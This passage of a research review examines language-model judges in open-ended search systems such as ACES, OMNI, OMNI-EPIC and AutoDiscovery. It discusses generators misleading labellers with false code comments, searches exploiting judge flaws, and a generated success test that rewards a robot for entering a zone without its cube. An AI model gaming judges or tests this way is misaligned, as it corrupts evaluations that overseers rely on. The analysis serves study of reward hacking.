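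None of this rules out a deliberate attempt to mislead. A stronger model might work out that its puzzles are sorted by their descriptions. Evidence of intent could include written reasoning about the labeller, or false comments that appear only when the model has been told that a labeller will read them. Neither account reports testing for this. The fix would be much the same whether or not the model meant to mislead, because the archive has to stop rewarding puzzles for their comments.

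### What hiding the comments fixed

Pourcel and colleagues made describing the puzzle a separate step from writing it (step 5 in the published system). The prompt for the new description contains the puzzle but not the target skills, so the model has no list to copy. Dharna and colleagues describe the change slightly differently, saying that the labeller receives the raw code without the generator's comments. In both versions, the generator can no longer pass a list of skills directly to the labeller.

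Pourcel and colleagues say only that this "mitigates" the problem, and some ways of misleading the labeller remain. A function named `traverse_tree` may not traverse a tree. The generator can also add useless code. The labeller's prompt asks which skills the puzzle actually uses, so a pointless recursive call could earn a puzzle the recursion label without any false statement. In the first version of the project, many puzzles moved the hard part of the work from the solution into the function that checks it, so the solution only had to supply a value. A labeller could correctly list the skills in such a puzzle even though a solver would need few of them.

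Software could assign some labels instead, since it can detect whether a function calls itself or uses bitwise operations, and a comment would not affect the result. Determining whether a puzzle needs recursion is harder, because a loop might also solve it. ACES gives the labeller one randomly chosen working solution, so the same puzzle could be assigned to different cells depending on the solution.

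Models also misjudge code when nobody is trying to mislead them. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight language models whether about 2,700 Java and Python functions were correct. Even the best model was often wrong. Judging correctness is a different task from listing skills, and newer models may do better, but the result supports running code whenever the question can be tested.

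A second measure of diversity, which the search doesn't use, can show whether the labels have stopped matching the puzzles. Pourcel and colleagues used embeddings for this. In the first version of the project, ACES produced the most varied puzzles according to two of three embedding models, so its variety was not confined to its own labels. A version of MAP-Elites that used one of these models to define its cells looked fairly diverse by that model, but less so by the other two. A search tends to look best by the measure it optimises, so measures it doesn't optimise are better evidence. They need to be computed on the code alone, without its comments.

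### When a model also judges quality

ACES used a model to assign cells but measured difficulty by running code. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) used language models both to assign cells and to score quality. They used MAP-Elites to evolve short texts, such as opinions about eating vegetables and stories about a spy and a politician. To score quality, they asked a model whether a text was good or on topic and used the probability of "yes" as the score. To assign a cell, they asked a question such as whether the opinion was positive or negative, and divided the range of probabilities into 20 intervals.

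They then compared the model's judgements with people's. Six annotators, co-authors and colleagues, rated 140 texts, five from each of 28 experiments. Two annotators scored each text from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced it, giving 280 ratings.

When the model sorted the texts, it agreed with an annotator on the category 73% of the time, as often as the two annotators agreed with each other. When both annotators chose the same non-neutral category, the model agreed 95% of the time. Sorting stories may be safer than sorting programs because all of a story's text is part of the story, while a program can contain a comment about recursion that doesn't affect what it does.

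People generally gave higher ratings to texts with higher quality scores, but this pattern did not hold among texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found phrasings that the model overrated.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The range is only 0.005 wide, and the annotators differed by 0.9 points on average. Even a judge that nobody had gamed might fail to rank texts within such a narrow range. Gaming would be a better explanation if people had clearly preferred texts with slightly lower scores, but Bradley and colleagues mention that preference only as a possibility.

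The ratings for each method are inconclusive because the table covers only 15 texts per method, and the methods that didn't use search sampled from a prompt that contained three hand-written examples.

| Method | Average human rating |
|---|---|
| No search, examples in a fixed order | 4.13 |
| No search, examples in a shuffled order | 3.50 |
| Random search, ignoring the model's score | 3.30 |
| Search for a high score only | 3.53 |
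| MAP-Elites with the model's score and cells | 3.90 |

Searching for a high score alone produced texts that people liked less than those from the fixed prompt. This is consistent with the search exploiting flaws in the judge, but shuffling the examples lowered the rating just as much without any search. MAP-Elites did better than searching for a high score alone, perhaps because its cells limited such exploitation, but a difference of 0.4 points on 15 texts could easily be chance.

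A judge that compared embeddings was easier to game than a language model. In four further experiments, Bradley and colleagues scored each opinion piece by how close its embedding was to that of a query, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The highest-scoring texts closely resembled the query. People rated the texts from these experiments 1.9 on average, compared with 3.2 for texts from matching experiments in which a language model was the judge. Each average covers only 20 texts, but the resemblance to the query shows how the search raised the scores.

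Bradley and colleagues suggest that future work use several different models as judges, in the hope that they have different blind spots. This would help against phrasings that only one model overrates, but it might not have helped ACES, because several labellers could have copied the same comment.

Dharna and colleagues report that another MAP-Elites project found its archive full of entries its scoring model had misjudged, and that the developers switched to a judge that compares candidates directly. A direct comparison can rank two texts even when both would score 0.997. But it requires an existing entry in the cell, and a false label in ACES could send a puzzle to an empty one.

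## OMNI and OMNI-EPIC, where a model chooses interesting tasks

ACES used a language model to sort puzzles that another model had written. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), short for Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness, uses one to help decide what an agent practises next. The agent is a neural network that learns by reinforcement learning. OMNI belongs to research on open-ended learning, which aims to build agents that acquire new skills indefinitely. A later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), has language models write each task as a program, so it is also a form of program search.

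### The limits of learning progress

An agent that practises random tasks wastes most of its time on tasks that are much too hard or already easy. One remedy is to favour tasks with high learning progress, meaning tasks where the agent's success rate is changing.

However, an agent could learn an endless number of tasks without gaining much. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. Each configuration takes some learning, so the rule keeps selecting them. Novelty formulas have a similar weakness, as with the robots that drove out of the open maze. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask a language model which tasks are interesting, by which they roughly mean worthwhile and sufficiently new.

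### How OMNI chooses a task

1. Test the agent on every task at regular intervals, and rescale its success rate so that random actions score 0 and perfect performance scores 1.
2. Keep two running averages of the result, a recent one, *p*ᵣ, and a slower one, *p*ₛ, that lags behind it.
3. Calculate the learning progress from the difference between the two.
4. Convert the learning progress into a weight, which is higher for tasks that are changing more than average.
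5. Ask a language model which tasks are boring, given what the agent can already do, and multiply their weights by 0.001.
6. Draw practice tasks at random in proportion to their weights.

The formula for step 3 is

$$\mathrm{LP}=\big|f(p_r)-f(p_s)\big|,\qquad f(p)=\frac{0.9\,p}{p+0.1\,(1-2p)}$$

The function *f* magnifies changes at low success rates. A gap between 10% and 20% gives a learning progress of 0.19, while a gap between 80% and 90% gives only 0.015. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, the agent also practises tasks it is forgetting.

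Steps 4 to 6 combine the two signals:

$$P(\text{task})\propto w(\mathrm{LP})\times m,\qquad m=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if interesting}\\ 0.001 & \text{if boring}\end{cases}$$

Suppose "collect 2 wood" has a learning-progress weight of 0.9 and "place table" has 0.3. With learning progress alone, the agent would practise collecting wood three times as often as placing a table. If the model labels "collect 2 wood" as boring, its weight falls to 0.0009, and the agent practises placing a table more than 99% of the time.

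The model judges tasks in rounds. OMNI first puts the task with the highest success rate in the interesting set, and the model marks any other tasks that are boring in comparison. OMNI then adds the remaining task with the highest success rate to the set, and repeats the process until every task has a label. For example, if the agent is best at collecting wood, the model should mark "collect 2 wood" to "collect 10 wood" as boring, leaving room for different tasks.

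### Results in three environments

Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with random task selection and with learning progress alone in three environments. Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. They treated 15 of its tasks as interesting and added 90 repeats, such as collecting several pieces of wood, and 1,023 dummy tasks that the agent always failed. BabyAI is a grid world where the agent follows instructions such as "go to a red ball". AI2-THOR simulates a kitchen in three dimensions.

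The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned at a success rate of 20% in the first two environments and 60% in the kitchen.

| Environment and tasks | Random tasks | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks and repeats (105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
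| AI2-THOR, no fixed list | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI's agents also learned more of Crafter's repetitive tasks, although they seldom practised them. This is plausible because an agent good at collecting one piece of wood can usually collect several.

The researchers also built an oracle, a hand-written rule that labels tasks correctly by their own definition of interestingness. OMNI did almost as well as the oracle in Crafter and BabyAI, but the prompt had given the language model much of the answer. The Crafter prompt included three worked examples, one of which showed that collecting two or three pieces of wood is boring if an agent can already collect wood. The oracle also treated repeats as boring, so the model could match it by following the pattern in the examples.

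The kitchen experiment used no worked examples. GPT-4 proposed new tasks after seeing which ones the agent could and couldn't do. The prompt specified that tasks should be both interesting and of the right difficulty, while the learning-progress baseline drew from random tasks, most of which were too hard. OMNI's lead of 13 to 2 may therefore come mainly from choosing easier tasks.

### Where the judge helped and where it went wrong

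A better test added 105 compound tasks to Crafter, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The worked examples covered only repeats, so the model had to infer that combining two known tasks adds little. In these shorter runs, agents learned 11 of the 15 interesting tasks with OMNI, 11 with the oracle and 9 with learning progress alone.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a judge that grouped task descriptions by embedding and treated tasks in the same group as boring. It did as well as the language model on repeats but significantly worse once compound tasks were included. An embedding can place "collect wood and stone" far from "collect wood" because the first phrase is longer and structured differently. The language model could take into account that an agent able to collect wood and to collect stone has little to gain from combining the two.

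In another test, Zhang and colleagues added tasks with the same goal but different wording, such as "gather wood" and "collect wood". The language model classified the reworded tasks as boring, as most people would. This was a mistake because the agent received each task description as an unordered set of words and had no knowledge of English, so it had to learn the meanings of "gather" and "collect" separately.

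On the full set of tasks, OMNI's agents then learned 307, hardly more than the 302 learned with learning progress alone and well below the oracle's 389. When the researchers added to the prompt that the agent didn't know synonyms, OMNI's agents learned 393. The judge had rated tasks as if the agent knew what people know; no agent or task generator had gamed it. The researchers had to find this mistake by comparing OMNI with an oracle, which they wouldn't have in a more complicated environment.

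### OMNI-EPIC writes the environment as well

OMNI's tasks all took place in existing environments. EPIC stands for "environments programmed in code", and OMNI-EPIC writes a new environment for each task in the PyBullet physics simulator. Its archive stores tasks as descriptions and code.

1. Choose an archived task at random and retrieve the tasks most similar to it, up to five that agents have learned and five that they have failed.
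2. Show these to a language model, Claude 3 Opus, and ask for a new task that is interesting and of suitable difficulty.
3. Have the model write the environment in Python, including a reward function to train the agent and a separate test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets several chances to repair it.
4. Ask a second model, GPT-4o, whether the task is interesting compared with the ten most similar tasks in the archive. If it isn't, discard it.
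5. Train an agent on the task, starting from the agent that learned the most similar archived task.
6. Run the success test. If the agent passes, archive the task as learned. If it fails, revise the environment and try again, then archive the task as failed if the agent still can't do it.

The second judgement is needed because the first model is given only a small part of the archive. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a researcher who has an idea after reading a few papers and then checks the wider literature to see whether it is new.

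The agents controlled a simulated robot that could drive, turn and jump, modelled on R2-D2 from *Star Wars*. In one run, they learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the second judge rejected one. The system built on earlier successes, for example by combining a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments into a harder crossing. After an agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the box.

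### What the ablations measured

To measure diversity, Faldor and colleagues ran OMNI-EPIC for 200 iterations without training any agents, and assumed that an agent would learn every task. They embedded the tasks' descriptions and code, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, and counted the cells they filled on a 50-by-50 grid. OMNI-EPIC filled more cells than a version without the archive and one without any notion of interestingness.

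They report that both differences were statistically significant, but each version had only three runs. If each run contributes one number, an exact form of the test they used can't give a *p*-value below 0.05 with so few runs. The measure also depends on text, so more varied wording alone would raise it.

A second measure, from five shorter runs with training, counts the tasks created by the system that an agent learns and a language model considers interesting. OMNI-EPIC again beat both versions. Measuring interest with a language model favours a system that selects tasks in the same way, but OMNI-EPIC also did better when the researchers counted all the learned tasks, whether or not the model considered them interesting.

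The third condition made no difference to OMNI-EPIC's count, because the model considered every learned task interesting. This may show that the generator worked well, but the judge's standard was also low. The prompt for the second judgement lets a task qualify by meeting any one of several criteria, such as being new, surprising, useful or fun to watch, so the judge could approve a near-copy of an old task for being useful.

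The version without interestingness removed both the second judgement and the request for interesting tasks in the first prompt, so we can't tell from the comparison which one mattered. In the short runs, the judge rejected so few tasks that the request probably accounted for most of the effect.

Other ablations changed what the generator knew or how the agents started. Unless noted, each result comes from one run, and the baseline is the 16 tasks learned in the full run described above.

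| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Show the generator random archived tasks instead of similar ones | 5 tasks learned |
| Hide the failed tasks | 7 tasks learned |
| Ask for interesting tasks but not learnable ones | none learned |
| Train every agent from scratch | median success rate of 36.8%, against 63.2% (five runs) |

The third row suggests that a task's interestingness is a poor guide to whether an agent can learn it. However, the prompt for that version also specified rich environments with many objects, which would have made the tasks harder anyway.

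### The comparison with human judgements

Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to watch videos of the robot and say whether it had completed the task described. Their answers agreed with the success test 72.7% of the time. The researchers did not ask whether the tasks were interesting, so the study does not measure how well the model's judgments of interestingness match people's.

It does show that the success test was often unreliable when compared with human judgment. Faldor and colleagues don't say how often the test passed a robot that people thought had failed. Those cases matter most for gaming, because they put a false success in the archive.

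### What the agent is trained to do

In both systems, the model's judgement of interest affects which tasks the agent practises but isn't used as a reward. An agent in OMNI gets the same reward for finishing a boring task as for finishing an interesting one, so training doesn't push it to make its behaviour look interesting.

In OMNI's kitchen, that reward came directly from a success test that GPT-4 wrote. For example, the test for slicing a potato with a knife required the potato to be visible, then the knife to be visible, and then the potato to be sliced. It didn't check whether the agent had picked up the knife.

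OMNI-EPIC separates the reward function, which the agent trains on, from the success test, which runs afterwards. Faldor and colleagues argue that this makes the test "less susceptible to reward hacking", since the agent never learns from it. This helps when the reward function and the test contain different mistakes. But one model writes both, in the same file and with the same helper functions, so they can easily contain the same mistake.

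The published code for one task has such a mistake. The robot must push a cube into a target zone, and this is the success test in simplified form:

```
def distance_to(thing):        # measured from the robot
    return length(position(thing) - position(robot))

def success():                 # has the cube reached the zone?
    return distance_to(zone) < zone_radius
```

The test measures the robot's distance from the zone, when it should measure the cube's. A robot that drives into the zone without the cube will pass. The reward function uses the same distance and gives a bonus for every moment the robot spends in the zone, so training encourages this shortcut. The code for another cube-pushing task in the same run measures the distance correctly.

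In a second task, the robot must push a box to a wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. The success test checks only whether the robot is touching the wall, so driving up to it is enough to pass. The reward function gives 10 points for each new contact, so the robot could keep earning points by backing away and bumping into the wall again.

These flaws are in the code, and the trained agents may not have exploited them. But they show that the generated tests and rewards are easier to exploit than the interestingness judge. GPT-4o received the code for both tasks and approved the tasks because its instructions were to judge whether they were interesting, not whether the tests matched the descriptions.

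Selection also makes faulty tests more common among the tasks recorded as learned. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks have a test that any agent can pass, and agents really learn half of the other 90. The archive then lists 55 tasks as learned, and 10 of them, or 18%, are false successes. The generator builds new tasks on these false successes, and an agent that took a shortcut may become the starting point for training on similar tasks. The problem partly corrects itself, because agents may fail the harder tasks that follow, and those failures become input to the generator.

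### Training a generator to please the judge

Neither system put much optimization pressure on its judge. In Crafter and BabyAI, OMNI's judge labelled a fixed list of tasks, which couldn't change in response to its judgements. In OMNI-EPIC, the generator writes new tasks but isn't trained on the judge's decisions. Approved tasks do become examples in later prompts, which is how false comments spread in ACES, but the judge approved almost everything in the short runs, so there was little selection.

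Zhang and colleagues warn that if someone fine-tuned a generator to produce tasks that the judge rates as interesting, the judge might no longer be a good indicator of interest. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

For example, suppose the judge wrongly approves one in 20 dull tasks, perhaps those with colourful scenery and an exciting description. If half of an untrained generator's tasks are dull, only about 5% of the approved tasks will be dull. Training can raise this share, because the generator gets the same reward for a dull task that the judge approves as for a good one. If these dull tasks are easier to write, the generator may learn to write little else, and the bias would then be in its weights as well as in the archive.

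Comparing each task with the archive gives some protection, since a repeated trick should stop looking new. But OMNI-EPIC gives its judge only the ten most similar tasks, and the judge can approve a task for reasons other than novelty. Faldor and colleagues also acknowledge that a generator could cycle between types of task that the judge keeps rejecting, though they think this is unlikely.

Zhang and colleagues propose updating the judge with human ratings as often as necessary. They call this open-endedness with human feedback, after the method of training language models on people's preferences. It would correct mistakes that people notice, but the generator could still learn to exploit the updated judge, so people would have to keep checking it.

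Neither paper tests how reliable the judge stays under this kind of training. OMNI-EPIC's longest run had 200 iterations and no trained agents, and its runs with training covered only a few dozen tasks each. Bradley and colleagues' search for highly rated texts optimized harder against its judge, but gave only weak evidence of gaming.

### Whether a model can recognise a new kind of interest

The argument for using language models as judges is that they learn from human writing, and people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring. A model can use this sense of what is interesting without anyone having to define it. Nobody has managed to reduce it to a formula, and Zhang and colleagues argue that attempts to do so have repeatedly produced trivial or pathological results. The compound tasks support the use of language models, because the model recognised a kind of triviality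 that embeddings missed.

One objection is that the model may recognise only what its training data treats as interesting, which is a problem for a method meant to find stepping stones. Lehman and Stanley, who co-wrote *OMNI*, had argued earlier that people can't identify the stepping stones to an ambitious goal in advance. If so, a model that imitates people's judgements will presumably dismiss some of the stepping stones that people dismiss. *OMNI* responds that people can often sense potential in an idea without knowing where it leads, as children do in play and scientists do when they explore a new field.

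Both positions can be partly right, because a judge may recognise potential much better than chance and still miss the most unusual stepping stones. How a system treats the tasks its judge dismisses therefore matters. OMNI keeps them at a thousandth of their former weight, so an agent might still practise one occasionally, whereas OMNI-EPIC discards them before any agent has tried them.

Faldor and colleagues can't rule out that their system reproduces environments from its models' training data. They searched online and found no matching environments, and they point out that familiar ones could still be useful for training. They also suggest that a growing archive could lead the models beyond human examples, but leave this for future research. OMNI-EPIC started with three tasks that had no moving objects and went on to generate tasks with moving platforms, levers and obstacles. Such tasks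 are new to the archive but common in video games, and the generator's prompt includes video games as a suggested source of inspiration.

### Safety in open-ended search

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020), an earlier paper that shares two authors with *OMNI*, argues that open-ended search has safety problems of its own, whatever algorithm it uses. Its main question is whether people can control the creativity of such a system productively and predictably. This is difficult because the search is valuable for producing things its designers did not expect, and unexpected results are the hardest to plan for.

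*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that most work on making AI systems follow human values assumes a system optimises a fixed objective that people have specified. An open-ended system has no such objective, and guidance that worked early in a search may stop working later, so people have to keep revising it. The synonym experiment is a small example, although its guidance was faulty from the start.

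Interesting tasks aren't necessarily safe. The prompt for OMNI-EPIC's task generator requires tasks to be harmless to people and consistent with human values. The second judge's prompt has no such requirement, so that step doesn't check whether the generator complied. This hardly matters for a toy robot in a simulator, but it would matter more if the system could download and modify other software or write any program, which Faldor and colleagues describe as the way to make it fully general.

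Zhang and colleagues suggest using feedback from people or other models to steer the judge away from dangerous tasks, and say researchers still need to find out how well this would work. In a system like OMNI-EPIC, the judge would also need to examine the reward function and the success test, because a task with a harmless description can have code that rewards something else.

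## AutoDiscovery and whether models judge interest as people do

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC used a language model to judge whether a task was interesting. AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, searches for hypotheses about a dataset and tests each one by running code. It replaces the model's judgment of interest with a measurement, rewarding a hypothesis when its test result changes the model's answer about whether it is true. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) compares this reward with a model's direct ratings, and three studies from 2026 check such ratings against human choices.

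### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

The search starts from a dataset and a description of it, without a research question.

1. Language-model agents propose an experiment on the data and a hypothesis that predicts its outcome.
2. AutoDiscovery asks the model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it any results. In the main experiments the model was GPT-4o and *n* was 30.
3. One agent writes Python code for the experiment and runs it. Other agents check the output and send faulty code back for repair.
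4. AutoDiscovery shows the model the results and asks the same question *n* more times.
5. It compares the two sets of answers and decides whether the hypothesis earns a reward.

The answers vary because the model's output is partly random, and the share of "true" answers serves as an estimate of the model's belief. If the model answers "true" *k*₀ times before seeing the results and *k*₁ times afterwards, its prior and posterior beliefs are

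$$\mathrm{Beta}(1+k_0,\;1+n-k_0)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Beta}(1+k_0+k_1,\;1+2n-k_0-k_1)$$

A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a probability. Its mean is the first number divided by the sum of the two. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior *p*₁ from the prior *p*₀, which is zero if they are identical and grows as the posterior favours values that the prior made unlikely:

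$$\mathrm{BS}=\int_0^1 p_1(\theta)\,\ln\frac{p_1(\theta)}{p_0(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

The search doesn't use this number directly. A hypothesis earns 1 if its mean belief reaches or crosses 50%, and 0 otherwise. Here are three invented cases with *n* = 30:

| Hypothesis | "True" before | "True" after | Mean belief | Bayesian surprise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 3 | 0.78 to 0.45 | 7.6 | 1 |
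| B | 27 | 6 | 0.88 to 0.55 | 8.4 | 0 |
| C | 16 | 13 | 0.53 to 0.48 | 0.2 | 1 |

B has the largest Bayesian surprise but receives no reward because its mean stays just above 50%, while C receives the full reward for a slight change in its mean. In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced this rule with a reward that grows with the change in the mean, because many informative hypotheses lay close to the 50% threshold.

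The tested hypotheses form a tree. Monte Carlo tree search starts at the root and favors branches where a large share of the hypotheses earned the reward, with a bonus for branches it has seldom tried. The bonus serves the same purpose as the children factor in the Darwin Gödel Machine's parent rule. The model then reads the hypotheses and results along the chosen path and proposes a new hypothesis.

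With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, this search found 5% to 29% more surprises than simpler strategies and did best on 17 datasets. A greedy search, which always expanded the best branch, did equally well when o4-mini, a reasoning model, replaced GPT-4o. These figures count rewards, so they don't measure whether people would find the results surprising.

### Four rewards and what people thought of the results

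Agarwal and colleagues ran the same tree search with four different rewards. One was Bayesian surprise. For the other three, they asked the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, and used the share of "yes" answers to each question as a reward. They pooled 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets, and three people rated each one. The raters, recruited online, had a master's degree or PhD in a technical or scientific field, though not necessarily the dataset's field. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

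| Reward used in the search | Human surprise | Human interest | Human usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model's rating of surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model's rating of interestingness | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model's rating of usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Bayesian surprise did far better than the other rewards at finding hypotheses that surprised people, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.71. Asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising did worst. Raters' agreement on surprise was 0.61 among those with little familiarity with the subject, 0.51 among those with medium familiarity and 0.71 among those with high familiarity. Agarwal and colleagues give no agreement figures for interest or usefulness.

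These numbers need some caution because the overall figure of 0.67 is higher than the figure for each of the three familiarity groups (0.64, 0.66 and 0.62), so it can't be their average. The paper's introduction also puts the number of hypotheses at "500+" rather than 1,620.

People's ratings for interest and usefulness barely differ between rewards. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these notions are too subjective for a model's version of them to guide a search. The table shows that people found the results of searching for what the model judged interesting no more interesting than the results of the other searches. OMNI-EPIC's human study could not have shown this, because participants judged only whether a robot had completed its task.

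But the model's notion of interest may not explain this result. All four searches used the same generator, whose prompt asked for a "creative and interesting" experiment, so the hypotheses may have been about as interesting as the generator could make them even without a reward. Ratings of hypotheses from a search without a reward would show whether the model's judgement added nothing or all four rewards helped equally. Bayesian surprise didn't raise human interest either, so these results don't support using it as a substitute for interestingness.

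### How a search could game surprise

A mistake in the analysis can earn the reward as easily as a discovery can. If faulty code shows no link between age and memory loss, the result contradicts the model's prior belief, so the hypothesis earns the reward.

The human ratings may not reveal this. The survey asked people how strongly they believed each hypothesis, so Agarwal and colleagues presumably counted a result as surprising when it conflicted with that belief. If so, a false result that contradicts common knowledge would count as surprising to people too.

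Two annotators checked 175 experiments on one dataset and judged that the code faithfully carried out the plan in 98% of them. Errors can be much more common among the surprising results. Suppose the other 2% of experiments reach the wrong conclusion, and 95% of the hypotheses the model rates as true are in fact true. Out of 1,000 such hypotheses, 50 are false, and sound experiments overturn 49 of them. Faulty experiments overturn 19 of the 950 true ones, so 28% of the surprises are errors. If 99% of the hypotheses are true, about two-thirds of the surprises are errors. Poudel and colleagues caught their KV cache exploits because the scores were implausible, but AutoDiscovery rewards implausible results.

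The model doesn't reliably discount such results itself. Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan, and its mean belief was 0.96. After they showed it 25 statements for the claim and 25 against, its belief fell to 0.51, as if it had started with no prior belief. Their formula makes the drop smaller by also counting the earlier answers, which gave 0.74.

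Even correct code can give a misleading result if the statistical test is weak. One example in the paper uses data from 80 brain donors to test whether education changes the link between Alzheimer's pathology and a cognitive score. The test found no effect, but one could easily go undetected in 80 people. If the model treats this null result as evidence against the hypothesis, a search can earn rewards by proposing plausible effects and testing them on too little data. The prompt encourages experiments on subsets of a dataset, which makes samples even smaller.

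No one has shown that the search learned to do this, but more of its surprises came from the model's belief in a hypothesis falling than rising. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) finds the same pattern in AutoDiscovery's results on a hurricane dataset, and argues that the reward measures a change in a model's belief, which can change without changing how anyone understands the phenomenon.

The prior belief can also be measured wrongly. The February 2026 revision describes a flaw in asking for yes-or-no answers. A model that leans moderately towards a hypothesis may answer "true" almost every time, so a mild guess looks like a firm conviction, and a result that contradicts it looks like a major surprise. The revision instead offers five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and lets the model decline to comment.

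A fixed prior also lets a search earn rewards repeatedly for much the same finding. Suppose an experiment unexpectedly finds that a drug works better in older patients. A hypothesis about patients over 70 should no longer be surprising, but it may still count as surprising because the model's prior doesn't include the first result. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that many of AutoDiscovery's surprises are spurious for this reason. Its method retrieves related earlier findings and shows them to the model before measuring its prior belief. AutoDiscovery merges duplicate hypotheses only after the search has ended, by which time they have already influenced which branches it explored.

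Testing a finding on new data is a better safeguard than changing the reward. Ai2 released AutoDiscovery to the public as an experimental tool in February 2026, and *How researchers are using AutoDiscovery* (Ai2, 2026) describes one of the system's hypotheses about invasive lobular carcinoma, a breast cancer that researchers had long thought provoked little immune response. AutoDiscovery found more immune activity than expected in a large cancer dataset, and follow-up research confirmed the pattern. The search can therefore find something real, but one success doesn't show how many of its surprising findings follow-up research would confirm.

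### Theorems that mathematicians single out

Mathematicians have left a large record of choices that can be used to test a model's opinion. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, used Mathlib, a library of theorems with computer-checked proofs. Mathematicians single out theorems there in at least three ways. Contributors list the main results of each file, 3,205 theorems in all. Curators link to theorems from lists such as "100 theorems". Comments in the code refer to 1,684 theorems by name, such as Fermat's little theorem.

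The judge, Qwen2.5-32B, rated how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem, without seeing its name. Gangloff compared its ratings with those of a statistical model that combines measurable features, such as the length of the proof relative to the statement and the chain of earlier results the proof relies on. The figures are the chance that each method ranks a singled-out theorem above another theorem in the same subfield, so guessing would score 0.5.

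| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Measured features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Both together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

When the judge could also read the proof, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them on curated lists. Gangloff attributes its advantage on the lists to its knowledge of which results people teach and survey. Memory of particular papers doesn't seem to explain the judge's performance. In a separate test, it had to pick out the results that authors stated in the introductions to their research papers, and it did slightly better on papers posted after its release than on older ones.

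The judge did worse at telling a theorem from close variants of it. A language model wrote duller variants of 1,467 singled-out theorems, for example by weakening a theorem's conclusion or restricting it to a special case. With trivial variants removed, the judge picked the original in 45% of groups, compared with 26% expected from guessing. Program search produces many small variations on programs it already has, so a judge used in a search often has to make this harder kind of choice.

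The judge did even worse on definitions, scoring 0.549 at recognising the ones that contributors list as important. The number of later results that use a definition predicted its importance better, at 0.677. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they enable. A good definition therefore resembles a stepping stone, and the judge could hardly recognise one in advance. This supports Lehman and Stanley's doubts about identifying stepping stones, although Gangloff's judges were models from 2024 and newer ones may do better.

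### Novelty in machine-learning code

Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, report closer agreement on an easier question. They studied agents that write programs for ten machine-learning competitions and revise them over up to ten working attempts. Three students with machine-learning experience rated 300 attempts by how far each departed from earlier attempts in the same run, from 0 (changing a learning rate) to 4 (rethinking the whole problem). Their agreement was 0.724 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

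Given the same scale and the earlier attempts, GPT-5 produced ratings that had a rank correlation of 0.732 with the human ratings. The best embedding measure, distance to the nearest earlier attempt, reached 0.637. Bhushan and colleagues also checked for common biases and found that GPT-5 didn't favour longer programs, favour its own programs over another model's, or become less accurate later in a run.

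They then compared novelty with usefulness. They measured the usefulness, or impact, of an attempt with score *S* as

$$\frac{S-S_{\text{baseline}}}{S_{\text{top}}-S_{\text{baseline}}}$$

where the baseline is a sample submission and the top score is the best human one. For each group of agents and for the human competitors, they correlated the change in novelty from one attempt to the next with the change in impact. The correlations ranged from −0.111 to 0.056, so a more novel attempt was hardly more or less likely to be an improvement. This doesn't rule out stepping stones, since an unusual attempt might pay off several steps later, but runs this short give that little time to happen.

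A second measure used embeddings to find the human solutions most similar to each program, from among the hundreds or thousands made public for the same competition. GPT-5 then rated from 0 to 4 how much the program's approach differed from theirs. Programs from the GPT-5 agent averaged 1.42, compared with 0.74 for gold-medal human solutions, but only 21% of the agent's runs did well enough for a medal.

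As a check, Bhushan and colleagues scored the novelty of programs written for a different competition. These averaged 2.39, the highest figure of all. Bhushan and colleagues find this reassuring because the agents' real attempts scored well below the unrelated programs. But if the measure were used as a reward, a program could raise its novelty score by solving the wrong problem. Requiring the program to also perform well on the right problem would remove most of that incentive.

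### Research questions and expert readers

In the third study, the judges and the experts disagreed. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, built RQ-Bench from 746 computer-science papers. Language models reconstructed each paper's research questions, 1,434 in all. Six models then read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored all the questions for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in the literature.

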